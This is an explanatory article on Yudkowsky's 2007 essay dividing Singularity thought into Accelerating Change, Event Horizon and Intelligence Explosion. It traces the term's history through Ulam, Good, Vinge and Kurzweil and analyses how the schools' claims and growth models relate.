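# Yudkowsky's "Three Major Singularity Schools": Accelerating Change, Event Horizon and Intelligence Explosion

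## The 2007 essay and the confusion it addressed

"The Singularity" is a name for a hypothetical turning point in history, after which technology, and above all intelligence greater than human, has changed the world so much that old expectations stop applying. Writers on the future have used the word since the 1980s without agreeing on what it means. In September 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and co-founder of a nonprofit called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, published a one-page essay on the disagreement, *Three Major Singularity Schools*. Yudkowsky (2007) argued that people who seemed to be discussing one idea were defending three, each with its own reasoning:

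- Accelerating Change, whose best-known advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil: technological change feeds on itself and so speeds up.
- The Event Horizon, which he credited to the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge: minds smarter than ours will make the future different in kind, perhaps impossible to foresee.
- The Intelligence Explosion, which he credited to the statistician I. J. Good and to himself: intelligence that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop.

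Yudkowsky thought the modest versions of the three schools' ideas supported each other and the ambitious versions mostly clashed. He complained that people mashed them together into "Singularity paste."

### The word before 2007

Vinge (2005) explained in his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* that the term "singularity" comes from mathematics and physics. In mathematics, it is a place where some regularity is lost, though nothing there has to become infinite. In physics, it is a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is harder to know.

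The earliest use of "singularity" for human history that Vinge cites is in *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary of the mathematician. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The obituary has only this one sentence on the subject. It is Ulam's paraphrase, so it is unclear which of the two men chose the word, and it does not mention thinking machines.

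The idea of machines that design better machines came from Good, who did not use the word "singularity". Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, was mostly concerned with a theory of how groups of brain cells work together, and he expected the first such machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. The passage that made the paper famous defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, found the same idea, still unnamed, in a paper Good wrote in 1959. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept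 of the Technological Singularity* credits Good with the whole concept, which is fair only if the concept means this feedback loop.

Vinge connected the word "singularity" with intelligent machines. In a 2001 interview, reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he remembered first using the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* calls a January 1983 column in the magazine *Omni* his "first in-print fling at the Singularity." In it, he wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. He was complaining partly as a novelist, because writers could no longer extrapolate honestly to an interstellar future, and a story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in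 between to keep the world intelligible.

Vinge gave a fuller statement in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium that contains ideas from all three schools that Yudkowsky later distinguished. He based his date on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He quoted Good's paragraph on the intelligence explosion, and described the outcome as an "opaque wall across the future" that science-fiction writers had begun to feel. He said that superhuman intelligence was the essential part, and that without it he foresaw only a glut of technical riches that nobody would properly absorb. But a hurried reader could still mistake the hardware trend, the intelligence explosion or the opaque wall for the Singularity itself.

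Some had already done so. In a 1989 story by Marc Stiegler, quoted in the *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction*, a character credits Vinge with the idea but leaves out superhuman minds, defining it as a time when technology changes too fast for people to keep up. Damien Broderick's book *The Spike*, first published in 1997, instead runs several ideas together. In two consecutive sentences of the *Excerpts from The Spike*, Broderick describes a future that becomes opaque, a machine that takes charge of its own development, and a machine speed that doubles every eighteen months "or much faster." He doesn't indicate there that a prediction horizon, a feedback loop and something like Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) are different claims, or that the feedback loop might end the regular doubling.

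Kurzweil's bestseller *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) brought the word to a much larger public. His definition, which MIT Libraries' *Year 145* (2011) quotes, is a future period when "the pace of technological change will be so rapid" that it transforms human life irreversibly. This definition doesn't require smarter-than-human minds, although they are prominent in the book. Kurzweil put the date at about 2045, which AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* traces largely to an extrapolation of hardware trends, combined with a guess about how much machine computation would disrupt human society. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Review of Kurzweil The Singularity is Near*, objects that Kurzweil's usage is vaguer than the older one, in which the word meant the arrival of machine superintelligence.

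Yudkowsky's essay ends by telling readers that the term's original meaning was the Event Horizon thesis of Vinge, "who coined the word." Given this history, both claims need correcting. Vinge's 1993 paper quotes Ulam's sentence and notes that von Neumann "even uses the term singularity," and Vinge repeated the credit in 2001 and 2005. By his own account, Vinge's contribution was to link the word to superhuman intelligence; he thought von Neumann had only normal technological progress in mind. Ulam's sentence starts from accelerating technology and ends at a limit on human affairs as we know them, so the oldest recorded sense falls somewhere between Accelerating Change and the Event Horizon.

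### Earlier attempts to separate the meanings

Others had noticed the confusion before Yudkowsky, and he had been present when they tried to sort it out. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* records that 13 did so and that Vinge replied. An open debate followed from 6 to 20 September on the email list of the Extropians, a circle of technology enthusiasts who hoped to overcome human biological limits. Yudkowsky contributed, but Good, who had been invited, did not.

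The philosopher Nick Bostrom began his comment by noting that different authors, and sometimes the same author on different occasions, used "the singularity" to mean at least three different things. He called them Verticality (technological progress so fast that its graph is nearly a vertical line), Superintelligence and Unpredictability. Bostrom wrote that Vinge seemed to believe in all three, but asked whether all three were part of the definition. If progress went vertical and superintelligence arrived, yet people could still predict a good deal, it was unclear whether there had been no singularity or whether there had been one and Vinge had misjudged its nature. Bostrom considered this a purely verbal question, but one worth settling so that people would stop talking past one another. He also regretted that anyone had made Unpredictability a defining feature, because if nothing about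 the world after the singularity can be known, there is no reason to try to steer towards a good outcome.

In his comment, Broderick passed on another three-way division, by the Swedish transhumanist Anders Sandberg. Sandberg's Transcension is a change into something more than human and unknowable. His Inflexion Point is the moment when an S-shaped curve of progress begins to level off. His Prediction Horizon is the date after which people today cannot foresee or understand much of what happens. Sandberg thought the Transcension was the most dangerous of these ideas because discussions of it so often ended with someone declaring that nothing could be said about the world afterwards, much as a believer might invoke the will of God.

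Neither list matches the one from 2007. Bostrom's Unpredictability and Sandberg's Prediction Horizon are both close to the Event Horizon. Verticality partly resembles Accelerating Change, but it describes a near-vertical line rather than Kurzweil's smooth exponential curve. Bostrom's Superintelligence is a kind of mind, however it comes into being, whereas the Intelligence Explosion is a claim about a process. The larger difference is that Bostrom and Sandberg separated the events or conditions that the word might refer to, while Yudkowsky, nine years later, separated arguments.

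An exchange from the first week of the 1998 debate helps explain why. Hanson had complained that discussions of the singularity broke up into lists of possibilities, so that no single view got enough criticism to make progress, and he wanted everyone to concentrate on Vinge's version. Yudkowsky (1998) replied on 11 September that Vinge's idea, "although correct," was too abstract for anyone to check for flaws. Somebody first had to develop it into a specific model with assumptions that an opponent could challenge. Otherwise people would be "battling analogies," which he thought could never be resolved. He listed factual questions that a real debate would depend on, including the progress of computing, the path a self-improving AI would take, and the ways human society might disrupt either. Hanson (1998) answered the same afternoon that he had asked about Vinge's concept in particular "to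 avoid this elephant that becomes all things to all people." He had wanted Vinge to supply the analysis, and if Vinge would not, he was content to establish that Vinge had none.

Hanson was right that Yudkowsky's own model rested on unusual assumptions, and that debating it meant working out what Yudkowsky meant instead of what Vinge meant. In his comment for the 1998 discussion, Yudkowsky also combined ideas he later separated. He defined the Singularity by runaway positive feedback and dismissed the question of what life would be like afterwards as unanswerable. By 2007 he had addressed both problems by stating each view as an argument and naming it.

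### The talk and the essay

Yudkowsky presented the three schools in a talk before he published the essay. He gave it at the Singularity Institute's second annual Singularity Summit, held at the Palace of Fine Arts in San Francisco on 8 and 9 September 2007. *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA* (Emerson, 2007) announced 17 speakers on artificial intelligence and the future of humanity. The science journalist Bailey (2007) reported in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, written for the magazine *Reason*, that about 600 people came. The LessWrong Wiki lists the talk as *The Singularity: Three Major Schools of Thought*. According to Bailey's summary, Yudkowsky dated Vinge's idea to the 1970s, some years earlier than Vinge did.

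The distinction was useful for understanding an objection from another speaker, Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research. He questioned whether progress was accelerating at all, pointing out that world economic output had grown at a fairly steady 1.6 percent a year for a century and that life expectancy showed no acceleration either. Kurzweil replied that his projections were mainly about information technology and, according to Bailey, added that output figures miss how much more capable products have become. Their dispute was about Accelerating Change. Steady economic growth over the past century is weak evidence about whether a machine could redesign itself, and it has no bearing on whether people could predict what such a machine would do.

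The institute published the written version on its blog on 30 September, according to the archive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as it is now called. For each school, Yudkowsky wrote a "core claim" and a "strong claim," which goes further and is easier to refute. Under Accelerating Change, the core claim is that the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect, and the strong claim is that technology follows curves smooth enough to date future inventions "with fair precision." A reader can therefore accept the core claim while distrusting every date in Kurzweil's book, and a missed date would weaken mainly the strong claim.

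One weakness of the device is that Yudkowsky wrote all six claims in his own words, including those of schools he did not belong to. He also listed advocates for each school as a whole, so a reader cannot tell whether Vinge, for example, is supposed to hold the strong claim or only the core one. He was unsure of one name and printed it as "Alvin Toffler(?)." He was not neutral either, and in a five-minute spoken introduction to the Singularity from the same year, he argued from the intelligence explosion alone.

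Yudkowsky counted a view as a school only if it had "an internal structure of argument, not just a definition," meaning premises and a conclusion that follows from them. His example of a failure came from an old Extropian list of frequently asked questions, which defined the Singularity as the "Inflection Point," the time when technological development is fastest, just before it begins to slow. This is the same as Sandberg's Inflexion Point. Yudkowsky asked what made such a moment interesting apart from its definition, and what would follow if it came. The definition gave no basis for answering either question. Kurzweil's definition would also fail on its own, but he qualifies as the advocate of a school because he supports it with an argument about exponential growth.

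The Extropians' sentence fails the test, though the idea behind it might pass. Growth that looks exponential often flattens when it meets a limit, and commentators in the 1998 discussion had cited world population as a case already under way. Someone could argue from this that the fastest technological change will be temporary, so forecasts based on today's curves will be too high. Yudkowsky did not consider this argument, which would be a thesis in his sense and a direct alternative to the strong claim of Accelerating Change.

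Yudkowsky also added a fourth meaning, "Apocalyptism," partly as a joke and partly as a complaint. It describes the impression left on someone who reads a blog post about a newspaper article about the Singularity and misses all three theses. Such a reader concludes that a bunch of crazy nerds expect something huge but unspecified to happen, and that this is "geek religion." Despite its name, Apocalyptism is an opinion about the believers and makes no claim about the future that evidence could support or refute.

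Examples were easy to find that month. While the Summit was under way, a user of the technology news site Slashdot posted a notice of it titled *Smarter-than-Human Intelligence & The Singularity Summit* (runamock, 2007), which treated the unpredictable future and Good's explosion as forms of one concept. An anonymous reader raised the serious objection that the process would stall if the best machine a designer can build improves more slowly than the designer does. Another reader told him to stop bringing logic and maths into it, because "This is the Nerd Rapture." The joke was already old; the SF Encyclopedia quotes "the Rapture for nerds" from Ken MacLeod's 1998 novel *The Cassini Division*.

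Yudkowsky blamed third-hand reporting for this sense of the word, but that is only part of the explanation. Several people who discussed Vinge's idea in 1998 knew it well and still saw religious themes in it. Sandberg warned of its "eschatological overtones," and the philosopher Max More, another of Hanson's commentators, thought much of its appeal came from Christian hopes of the end times. In his own comment that year, Yudkowsky called the moment when self-improving machines take off the "Techno-Rapture."

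## What each school claims, and whether its named advocates held it

### Accelerating Change

The core claim of Accelerating Change is that technological change feeds on itself and so speeds up. It is faster now than it was 500 years ago, and it was faster then than 5,000 years ago. But "our intuitions about change are linear," Yudkowsky wrote, meaning that people expect about as much change in the future as they have seen in their own lifetimes. The recent past is therefore "not a reliable guide" to how much change is coming. The strong claim is that technological change follows "smooth curves, typically exponential" (multiplying by the same factor in each equal period). In Yudkowsky's summary, this lets forecasters date inventions "with fair precision," including the creation of artificial intelligence. He named Kurzweil, "Alvin Toffler(?)" and the futurist John Smart as advocates.

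Kurzweil held the core claim of Accelerating Change. In "The Six Epochs," the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he contrasted an "intuitive linear" view of history with a "historical exponential" one. He explained that even experts fall into the linear view because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight. His example was the biochemists of 1990 who, after spending a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome, doubted that anyone could finish the job in fifteen years. He estimated that the rate of "paradigm shift," the replacement of one basic technical approach with another, doubles every decade. On that basis, the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000.

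Kurzweil explains the acceleration by what he calls the law of accelerating returns. His 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* applies it to every evolutionary process, biological or technological. Each stage supplies methods that help produce the next, so the rate of progress grows exponentially, and so do the "returns," such as speed and cost-effectiveness. He adds a second feedback loop, in which people put more resources into improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, so "the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially." His example in the 2005 book is computing, which grew from a handful of projects in the 1940s to an industry with revenues of more than a trillion dollars.

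Kurzweil (2005), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to the book, derived the basic exponential from two assumptions. The velocity of computation, V, is proportional to the world's knowledge, W:

V = c₁W

Knowledge in turn grows at a rate proportional to the velocity of computation:

dW/dt = c₂V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, whose solution is W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t), so knowledge grows exponentially. The growth rate in this simple model, c₁c₂, is constant, but Kurzweil's data suggested that the real rate was rising.

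Yudkowsky's phrase "typically exponential" leaves out this second level of growth, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking. The shrinking makes it harder to predict dates, because a forecaster also has to estimate how quickly the growth rate is changing. Kurzweil's own arithmetic was fairly rough. He expected 25 years to bring as much progress as a century would at the current pace, but if the pace doubles every ten years, that much progress would take about 30 years.

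Kurzweil nevertheless gave dates. In 2005 he expected supercomputers to have the hardware to emulate human intelligence by about 2010, and personal computers by about 2020. He expected effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s, and computers that could pass the Turing test, by conversing so well that a judge cannot tell them from a person, by the end of the 2020s. In an interview about his 2024 book on the American radio programme Science Friday, he kept 2029 for the Turing test, though he thought it would probably happen sooner, and 2045 for the Singularity.

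Kurzweil held the strong claim too, but with a condition that Yudkowsky left out. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, a reply to the technology writer Kevin Kelly, Kurzweil (2006) insisted that a forecaster must make sure, before extending a trend, that the technologies needed to sustain it are available and "will not saturate." His dates therefore depend on judgements about particular technologies as well as the shape of a curve.

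Kurzweil also accepted much of the Intelligence Explosion. In the 2005 book he imagined 1,000 scientists, each 1,000 times more intelligent than today's and working 1,000 times faster. He thought one of their first inventions would be technology to make themselves even more intelligent. In *Epilogue*, Kurzweil (2005) wrote that machine intelligence built on an understanding of the brain would improve its own hardware and software "in a rapidly accelerating iterative process," up to a physical limit he put at about 10⁹⁰ calculations per second for the whole universe. But he did not accept a break in the curve. He told Kelly that the growth is smooth and that the Singularity "is not a discrete event." He also expected the improving minds to be largely human, merged with their machines.

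Kurzweil rejected the strong claim of the Event Horizon but accepted something close to its core claim. He asked how people whose brains manage 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ calculations per second could imagine what a civilisation with 10⁶⁰ would be thinking in 2099. He answered that they could still have "meaningful insights" into it, much as physicists reason about the inside of a black hole without having entered one. In his reply to Kelly he described seeing past the horizon as "difficult rather than impossible." He also thought the difficulty would be temporary, because people who merged with the technology would be able to understand more. The publisher's summary of his *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) is similarly mixed. It predicts that by 2045 people will connect their brains to AI, multiply their intelligence a millionfold and expand their consciousness "in ways we can barely imagine." The New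 Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right* calls his Singularity "somewhat hard to pin down by design." That is a reasonable complaint about the word, but his view of prediction is clear enough.

The other two names, Smart and Toffler, fit less closely. Smart belongs under the heading because he spoke on theories of accelerating change at the 2006 Summit, according to the *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links*. But his explanation, as Kurzweil reported it, was that development inevitably compresses matter, energy, space and time, which is a different argument from the law of accelerating returns. Toffler's bestseller *Future Shock* (1970) was about the strain of living through ever faster change. That concern fits the core claim, but the strong claim requires much more, so Yudkowsky's question mark by Toffler's name was sensible.

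### The Event Horizon

In Yudkowsky's account, the core claim of the Event Horizon school starts from the premise that humans have been the most intelligent beings on the planet for a hundred thousand years, and that human brains produced all social and technological progress. Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, through artificial intelligence or brain-computer interfaces. This will make the future "weirder by far than most science fiction," with a difference in kind that goes beyond better gadgets. The strong claim is that the future after the creation of superhuman minds is "absolutely unpredictable," because anyone who wants to foresee the actions of such a mind must be "at least that smart" too. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the chess computer Deep Blue. The only advocate he lists is Vinge.

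Vinge's 1993 paper contains the core claim, but also large parts of the other two schools. It begins with the acceleration of technological progress, which he called the central feature of the century. He then listed four ways superhuman intelligence might arise: computers might "wake up"; large networks and their users might "wake up" together; people might become superhuman through close links with computers; or biologists might improve the human brain. The first three depend on better hardware, so he used its "amazingly steady curve" to predict that superhuman intelligence would arise between 2005 and 2030. He wrote in the original paper that he based this belief "largely" on the hardware trend, but he dropped "largely" from *Technological Singularity*, a slightly changed version of the paper (Vinge, 1993).

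This is a cautious form of the reasoning behind Accelerating Change. A 25-year window is too wide to count as "fair precision," and Vinge did not assume the trend would continue. He wrote that if the human brain turned out to be far more powerful than most researchers assumed, hardware progress might level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work needed to continue it. He also used the trend only to estimate when superhuman minds would arrive, and did not extend it past that point.

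For that period Vinge relied on an argument much closer to the Intelligence Explosion. He saw no reason why progress driven by greater-than-human intelligence would not include the creation of "still more intelligent entities," on a still shorter timescale. He compared this with the step from animals to humans. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while humans can try out possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that minds able to run such simulations faster still would be as far from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. He wrote that Good had "captured the essence of the runaway." Later in the paper he called this "intellectual runaway" the essence of the Singularity, although he had earlier said the essence was "the superhumanity." These are different, since a superhuman mind could exist without setting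 off a runaway. Judging by this paper alone, a reader could put Vinge in Good's school as easily as in his own.

The Event Horizon claim also appears in Vinge's image of the "opaque wall," but he said a fair amount about what lay behind the wall. He distinguished "weak superhumanity," a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity," a mind of a better kind. He suggested that a dog's mind running at enormous speed for a thousand years might never reach a single human insight. He thought people's "best guesses" about the later world would come from considering strong superhumanity. He expected strongly superhuman beings to communicate at very high bandwidths and to copy and merge parts of themselves. He considered human extinction possible, and he thought some notions of ethics would still apply.

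Several commentators on Vinge's idea in 1998 attacked the claim that superhumans would be unknowable, and he replied by separating a mild version of the claim from a strong one. The mild version, which he still thought "very credible," was that superhuman intelligence would produce forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past." He admitted he had no decisive argument for the strong version, though his intuition still favoured it. Over the previous five or ten years, he had also come to see "greater and greater plausibility for a more level-headed view," close to the one Hanson had urged.

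In his sketch of that view, the conscious part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a human mind, while the parts below it coordinated vast amounts of information. It would resemble a person with "extraordinarily good 'intuition,'" which people can more or less imagine. Hanson had also asked him to rebuke fans who used his idea to shut down analysis. Vinge didn't quite do so, but he answered that he enjoyed speculating about superhumans, and that doing so would be "a matter of life and death" if the transition were slow.

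In a message that Hanson forwarded to the Extropians' list on 16 September 1998, Vinge repeated the mild version and added that it left the form of the post-human world entirely open. He considered speculation about that world relevant and thought some scenarios more likely than others. He joked that he usually began by admitting he had no business speculating.

Vinge did not move steadily away from the strong version. In *The Technological Singularity*, a set of notes for a talk, Vinge (2010) kept the dates of 2005 to 2030. He asked whether people now knew more about the world after the Singularity, and answered "no," because the intelligence of the leading players "would be beyond us." But he also suggested that machines would have good reason to keep ordinary humans around as an "all-purpose backup" in case of disaster.

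"Absolutely unpredictable" is an unfair account of Vinge's considered position, though Yudkowsky did not invent the extreme version. Two of the 1998 commentators quoted Vinge as having said that things beyond the singularity are "completely unknowable," and he confirmed that he had this intuition. But the claim he was prepared to defend was a comparison with earlier progress, and he had said so nine years before Yudkowsky's essay, in a discussion to which Yudkowsky also contributed. The supporting argument, that predicting a mind requires being at least as smart as it is, is not really Vinge's either. He did not make it in 1993, and when he came to what would happen a month or two after the event, he wrote, "I have only analogies to point to." The strong claim is better read as Yudkowsky's attempt to supply Vinge's intuition with a premise and a conclusion.

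### The Intelligence Explosion

The core claim of the Intelligence Explosion school is that intelligence has always been the source of technology, so if technology can "significantly improve on human intelligence," it "closes the loop" and creates positive feedback. Yudkowsky wrote that people with brain-computer interfaces would probably use their better minds to design the next generation of interfaces, and that "the smarter you get, the more intelligence you can apply" to getting smarter.

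The strong claim is that this cycle "goes FOOM," like a nuclear chain reaction gone critical. Each improvement in intelligence triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size (an average here called the multiplication factor), though growth need not be smoothly exponential. Progress starts to run at the speed of transistors instead of human neurons and produces superintelligence, meaning minds "orders of magnitude more powerful than human," before reaching physical limits. Yudkowsky named Good and himself as advocates.

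Good's argument of 1965 is shorter and breaks down into five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far outdoes every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is one such activity.
3. So it could design even better machines.
4. An intelligence explosion would then "unquestionably" follow.
5. The first such machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

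The first three steps are reasonably secure. If the best human designers have built the machine, and the machine is a much better designer than they are, it should be able to improve on their work. Good gave no argument for step four, saying only that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. An explosion requires each successor to find a worthwhile improvement too, and improvements might become harder to find faster than the machines become better at finding them. Good also assumed that the machine would design better machines because it could, without asking whether it would have the materials, the time or any reason to do so. He didn't say how fast the process would be, and it might take days or centuries.

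The argument also doesn't show how to get the first ultraintelligent machine, since the definition assumes one. Good addressed that problem separately in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, where he held that the machine's designers would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both. The problem mattered to him because he believed that "the survival of man" depended on building such a machine early (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*).

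Kurzweil used Good's passage as an epigraph in 2005 but ended the sentence just before the condition about docility in step five. Vinge quoted the passage in full and objected that Good had not pursued the "most disturbing consequences." In Vinge's view, such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

Good also thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but his reasoning about what such a machine could do does not depend on that forecast.

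Yudkowsky widened Good's starting point. His core claim needs only a significant improvement on human intelligence, in people or in machines, while Good's machine has to outdo everyone at everything. He also stated a condition for the explosion, a multiplication factor above one, where Good had only asserted that an explosion would happen. Stating the condition doesn't prove that it holds, but it gives critics a specific claim to dispute. Yudkowsky was less careful in his short spoken introduction of the same year, where he told his audience that the process accelerates if people can improve intelligence "even a little," and compared it to a pen balanced on one end. The written core claim requires a significant improvement, and its strong version makes the outcome depend on how much further improvement each one leads to.

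Yudkowsky also added a timescale. In the September 2007 talk, as Bailey reported it, he asked the audience to imagine a mind sped up a millionfold, which could do a year's thinking every 31 seconds. The arithmetic is right, since a year has about 31.5 million seconds. Good had already expected computers to have an advantage in pulse speed, but in his famous paragraph he didn't use it to draw any conclusion about the pace of the explosion. Vinge had used the same factor of a million in 1993, when he asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who thought a million times more slowly. He thought the prisoner would eventually find a way out, but he classed this kind of mind as weak superhumanity. By Vinge's standard, the 31-second example explains why progress might become very fast, but not why the minds would become better.

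### People and theses

None of the four main figures kept to one school, which is an obvious objection to the scheme. Yudkowsky had a partial answer. Bailey quoted him as concluding that the schools "don't imply each other or require each other, but they support each other." If so, a writer who holds one core claim has some reason to hold the others, and we should expect overlap. The problem is that the word "school" and the lists of advocates suggest that each person belongs to only one.

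Assigning Vinge to one school hides how his ideas fit together. He told Bostrom in 1998 that near-vertical progress was "just a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence. In the sequence he described, better hardware makes superhuman minds possible, those minds speed up progress and produce successors, and people understand the results less well than they understood earlier inventions. Yudkowsky's division is useful for testing each step in that sequence, but much less useful for deciding which school Vinge belongs to. The essay sorts theses, and its named advocates are best read as the writers most associated with each one.

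Yudkowsky's own 1998 commentary combines ideas from two of the schools. It divides the runaway feedback that defined the Singularity for him into two stages. In the slower one, Horizon, technology and intelligence improve each other, perhaps for a generation. In the faster one, Transcend, an AI rewrites itself, and the entire process "can take a fraction of a second." This is already the strong Intelligence Explosion. He answered the question of what life would be like afterwards only with "Mu," a Zen reply that rejects the question, because human expectations rest on evolution, everyday physics and the game theory of mortals, and he thought none of these would survive. That is very close to the strong Event Horizon. He also said that Vinge's dates, 2005 to 2030, were exactly his own guess.

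Like Vinge, he did not keep to his refusal. In the same piece he imagined the Earth and Sun turned into computing elements, and argued that superintelligent beings would work out what was truly good and act on it.

By 2007 Yudkowsky answered the question differently. In the spoken introduction he said that what an AI would do "depends on the specific makeup of the AI," because the term covers every possible mind that doesn't work like a human one. On this view, people might influence the future after the explosion by choosing which kind of mind went through it first. On his website he called everything he had produced in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete," and that includes the 1998 commentary.

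## Whether the claims support or contradict each other

Yudkowsky called the three schools "logically distinct" in the essay. Three weeks earlier, in the talk that Bailey reported, he had gone further, saying that none of them implied or required another. Claims are distinct if they differ at all, but they are logically independent only if every combination of them being true or false is possible, including all of them being true. Contradictory claims cannot all be true, so if Yudkowsky was right that the strong claims contradict each other, only the core claims can be independent.

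### The core claims

Each core claim can be true while another is false. Suppose materials, medicines and ordinary computers improve faster and faster for centuries, but nobody makes a mind smarter than a human's. Then the core claim of Accelerating Change would be true and that of Event Horizon would be false.

The Event Horizon's core claim could come true without the acceleration that Accelerating Change describes. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2010) describes a case in which human intelligence stays constant, while machine intelligence starts far below it and rises by the same amount each year. People notice small differences between minds near their own level but overlook large ones between much weaker minds, so the machines seem to make little progress for decades and then to pass the human range very quickly.

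The Intelligence Explosion's core claim is conditional, so it could be true even if nobody ever builds an improved mind, whereas the Event Horizon's core claim includes a forecast that somebody soon will. The feedback loop might also be real but weak, with each improvement leading to a smaller one until the process stops. People would then end up somewhat smarter, and the world might not become strange.

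Independent claims can still support each other. One claim supports another if learning that it is true makes the other more probable. If A raises the probability of B, then B raises the probability of A by the same proportion. Accelerating progress makes it more likely that somebody will soon build a smarter mind, so news that such a mind was close would also be some evidence of acceleration. The link to the Intelligence Explosion is weaker, because evidence that smarter minds are coming doesn't show that they could improve themselves. Such evidence supports the core claim only if that claim includes a prediction that they will actually do so.

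This support is easy to overrate. Someone who accepts all three core claims because of Moore's law has only one piece of evidence, which bears mainly on Accelerating Change. Sandberg thought that historical growth data probably couldn't support or refute either an intelligence explosion or a limit on prediction. Fitting a curve to past data helps only if the process that leads to the singularity has already begun.

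### Accelerating Change and the Event Horizon

Yudkowsky gives one example of a contradiction, in which a forecaster extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what 2099 will be like. This requires outguessing superhuman minds, which is impossible according to the strong Event Horizon claim.

The conflict between Accelerating Change and Event Horizon disappears if forecasts stop at the arrival of AI, which is the essay's only example of an invention that curves can date. Someone could use the curves to predict when AI will arrive and decline to predict anything later, much as Vinge did.

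The two claims contradict each other only if the curves have no end date. Kurzweil's curves had none, since he gave estimates for 2099, so the example is a fair objection to him, but it doesn't show that the strong claims conflict as Yudkowsky worded them. Even if we could correctly forecast how many calculations per second the world's computers will perform in 2099, we might know very little about that future, because we wouldn't know what they were calculating. But if the future is "absolutely unpredictable," we can't predict even that number.

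### Accelerating Change and the Intelligence Explosion

If computing power doubles every two calendar years, it grows 32-fold in ten years. Yudkowsky's objection is that the two years measure how long human engineers take. Suppose instead that the engineers are programs running on the hardware they design, so that each doubling of its speed also doubles the speed at which they work. They still need two years of their own time for each doubling, but the calendar time keeps halving:

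2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 4 years

The 32-fold increase now takes 3.875 years, and in theory an infinite number of doublings fits into four years. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) did the same calculation with a first doubling of 18 months and got a total that converges to 36 months. He concluded only that progress should be well ahead of the old curve once researchers can use their inventions to speed up their own thinking. He did not offer the 36 months as a realistic estimate, because growth would run into physical limits and researchers also need fast tools and sensors.

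Both cases follow from a general growth law. If X is the level of technology or knowledge and g is a constant,

dX/dt = gX^φ

Growth is exponential with a constant doubling time when φ = 1, and slower than exponential when φ is below 1. When φ is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and X becomes infinite at a finite date. The programs that redesign their own hardware correspond to φ = 2. If their speed rises continuously instead of jumping after each doubling, the four years become about 2.9.

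Sandberg reviewed several models in which growth becomes infinite at a finite date. One, by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, starts when machines reach roughly human ability in computer science. Money buys more machine researchers, and the larger the research community, the faster the price of computing falls. Sandberg assumed that the original human community could halve that price every four years. If spending at first adds research capacity equal to that of the whole human community each year, growth becomes infinite after about four and a half years. With a hundredth of the spending, it takes about 21 years.

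A model that predicts infinite growth can be taken seriously without believing in the infinity. Sandberg compared the infinity with those in theories of gravity, which mark where a theory stops applying. World population followed such a curve until about 1970 and then fell below it. A forecaster using the curve in 1960 would have been badly wrong about the next century, even though the curve fitted the recent past.

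In a discussion with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, which Sandberg quotes, Kurzweil said exponents above 1 were hard to justify theoretically, and he found infinite information too unlikely to accept. But his own model only narrowly avoids it. The model's second level of growth comes from computing resources that rise exponentially by themselves. Sandberg pointed out that if more knowledge increased those resources at all, this model would also reach infinity in finite time.

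Smooth curves and runaway growth are mathematically compatible. The curve for φ = 2 is smooth up to the date when it becomes infinite, and someone who knew g and φ could use it to predict when things will happen. The claims contradict each other when a forecaster assumes that the doubling time of the human era still holds after humans have stopped doing the research.

In 2001, Yudkowsky asked Kurzweil in person why a single trend line ran through a $1,000 computer as powerful as a human brain, one a thousand times as powerful and one a billion times as powerful. Kurzweil replied that superintelligence would keep Moore's law going. He also seemed to suggest that the work might get harder at the same rate as the minds doing it got better. Yudkowsky reported the exchange twelve years later and acknowledged that Kurzweil had answered off the cuff and might since have changed his answer.

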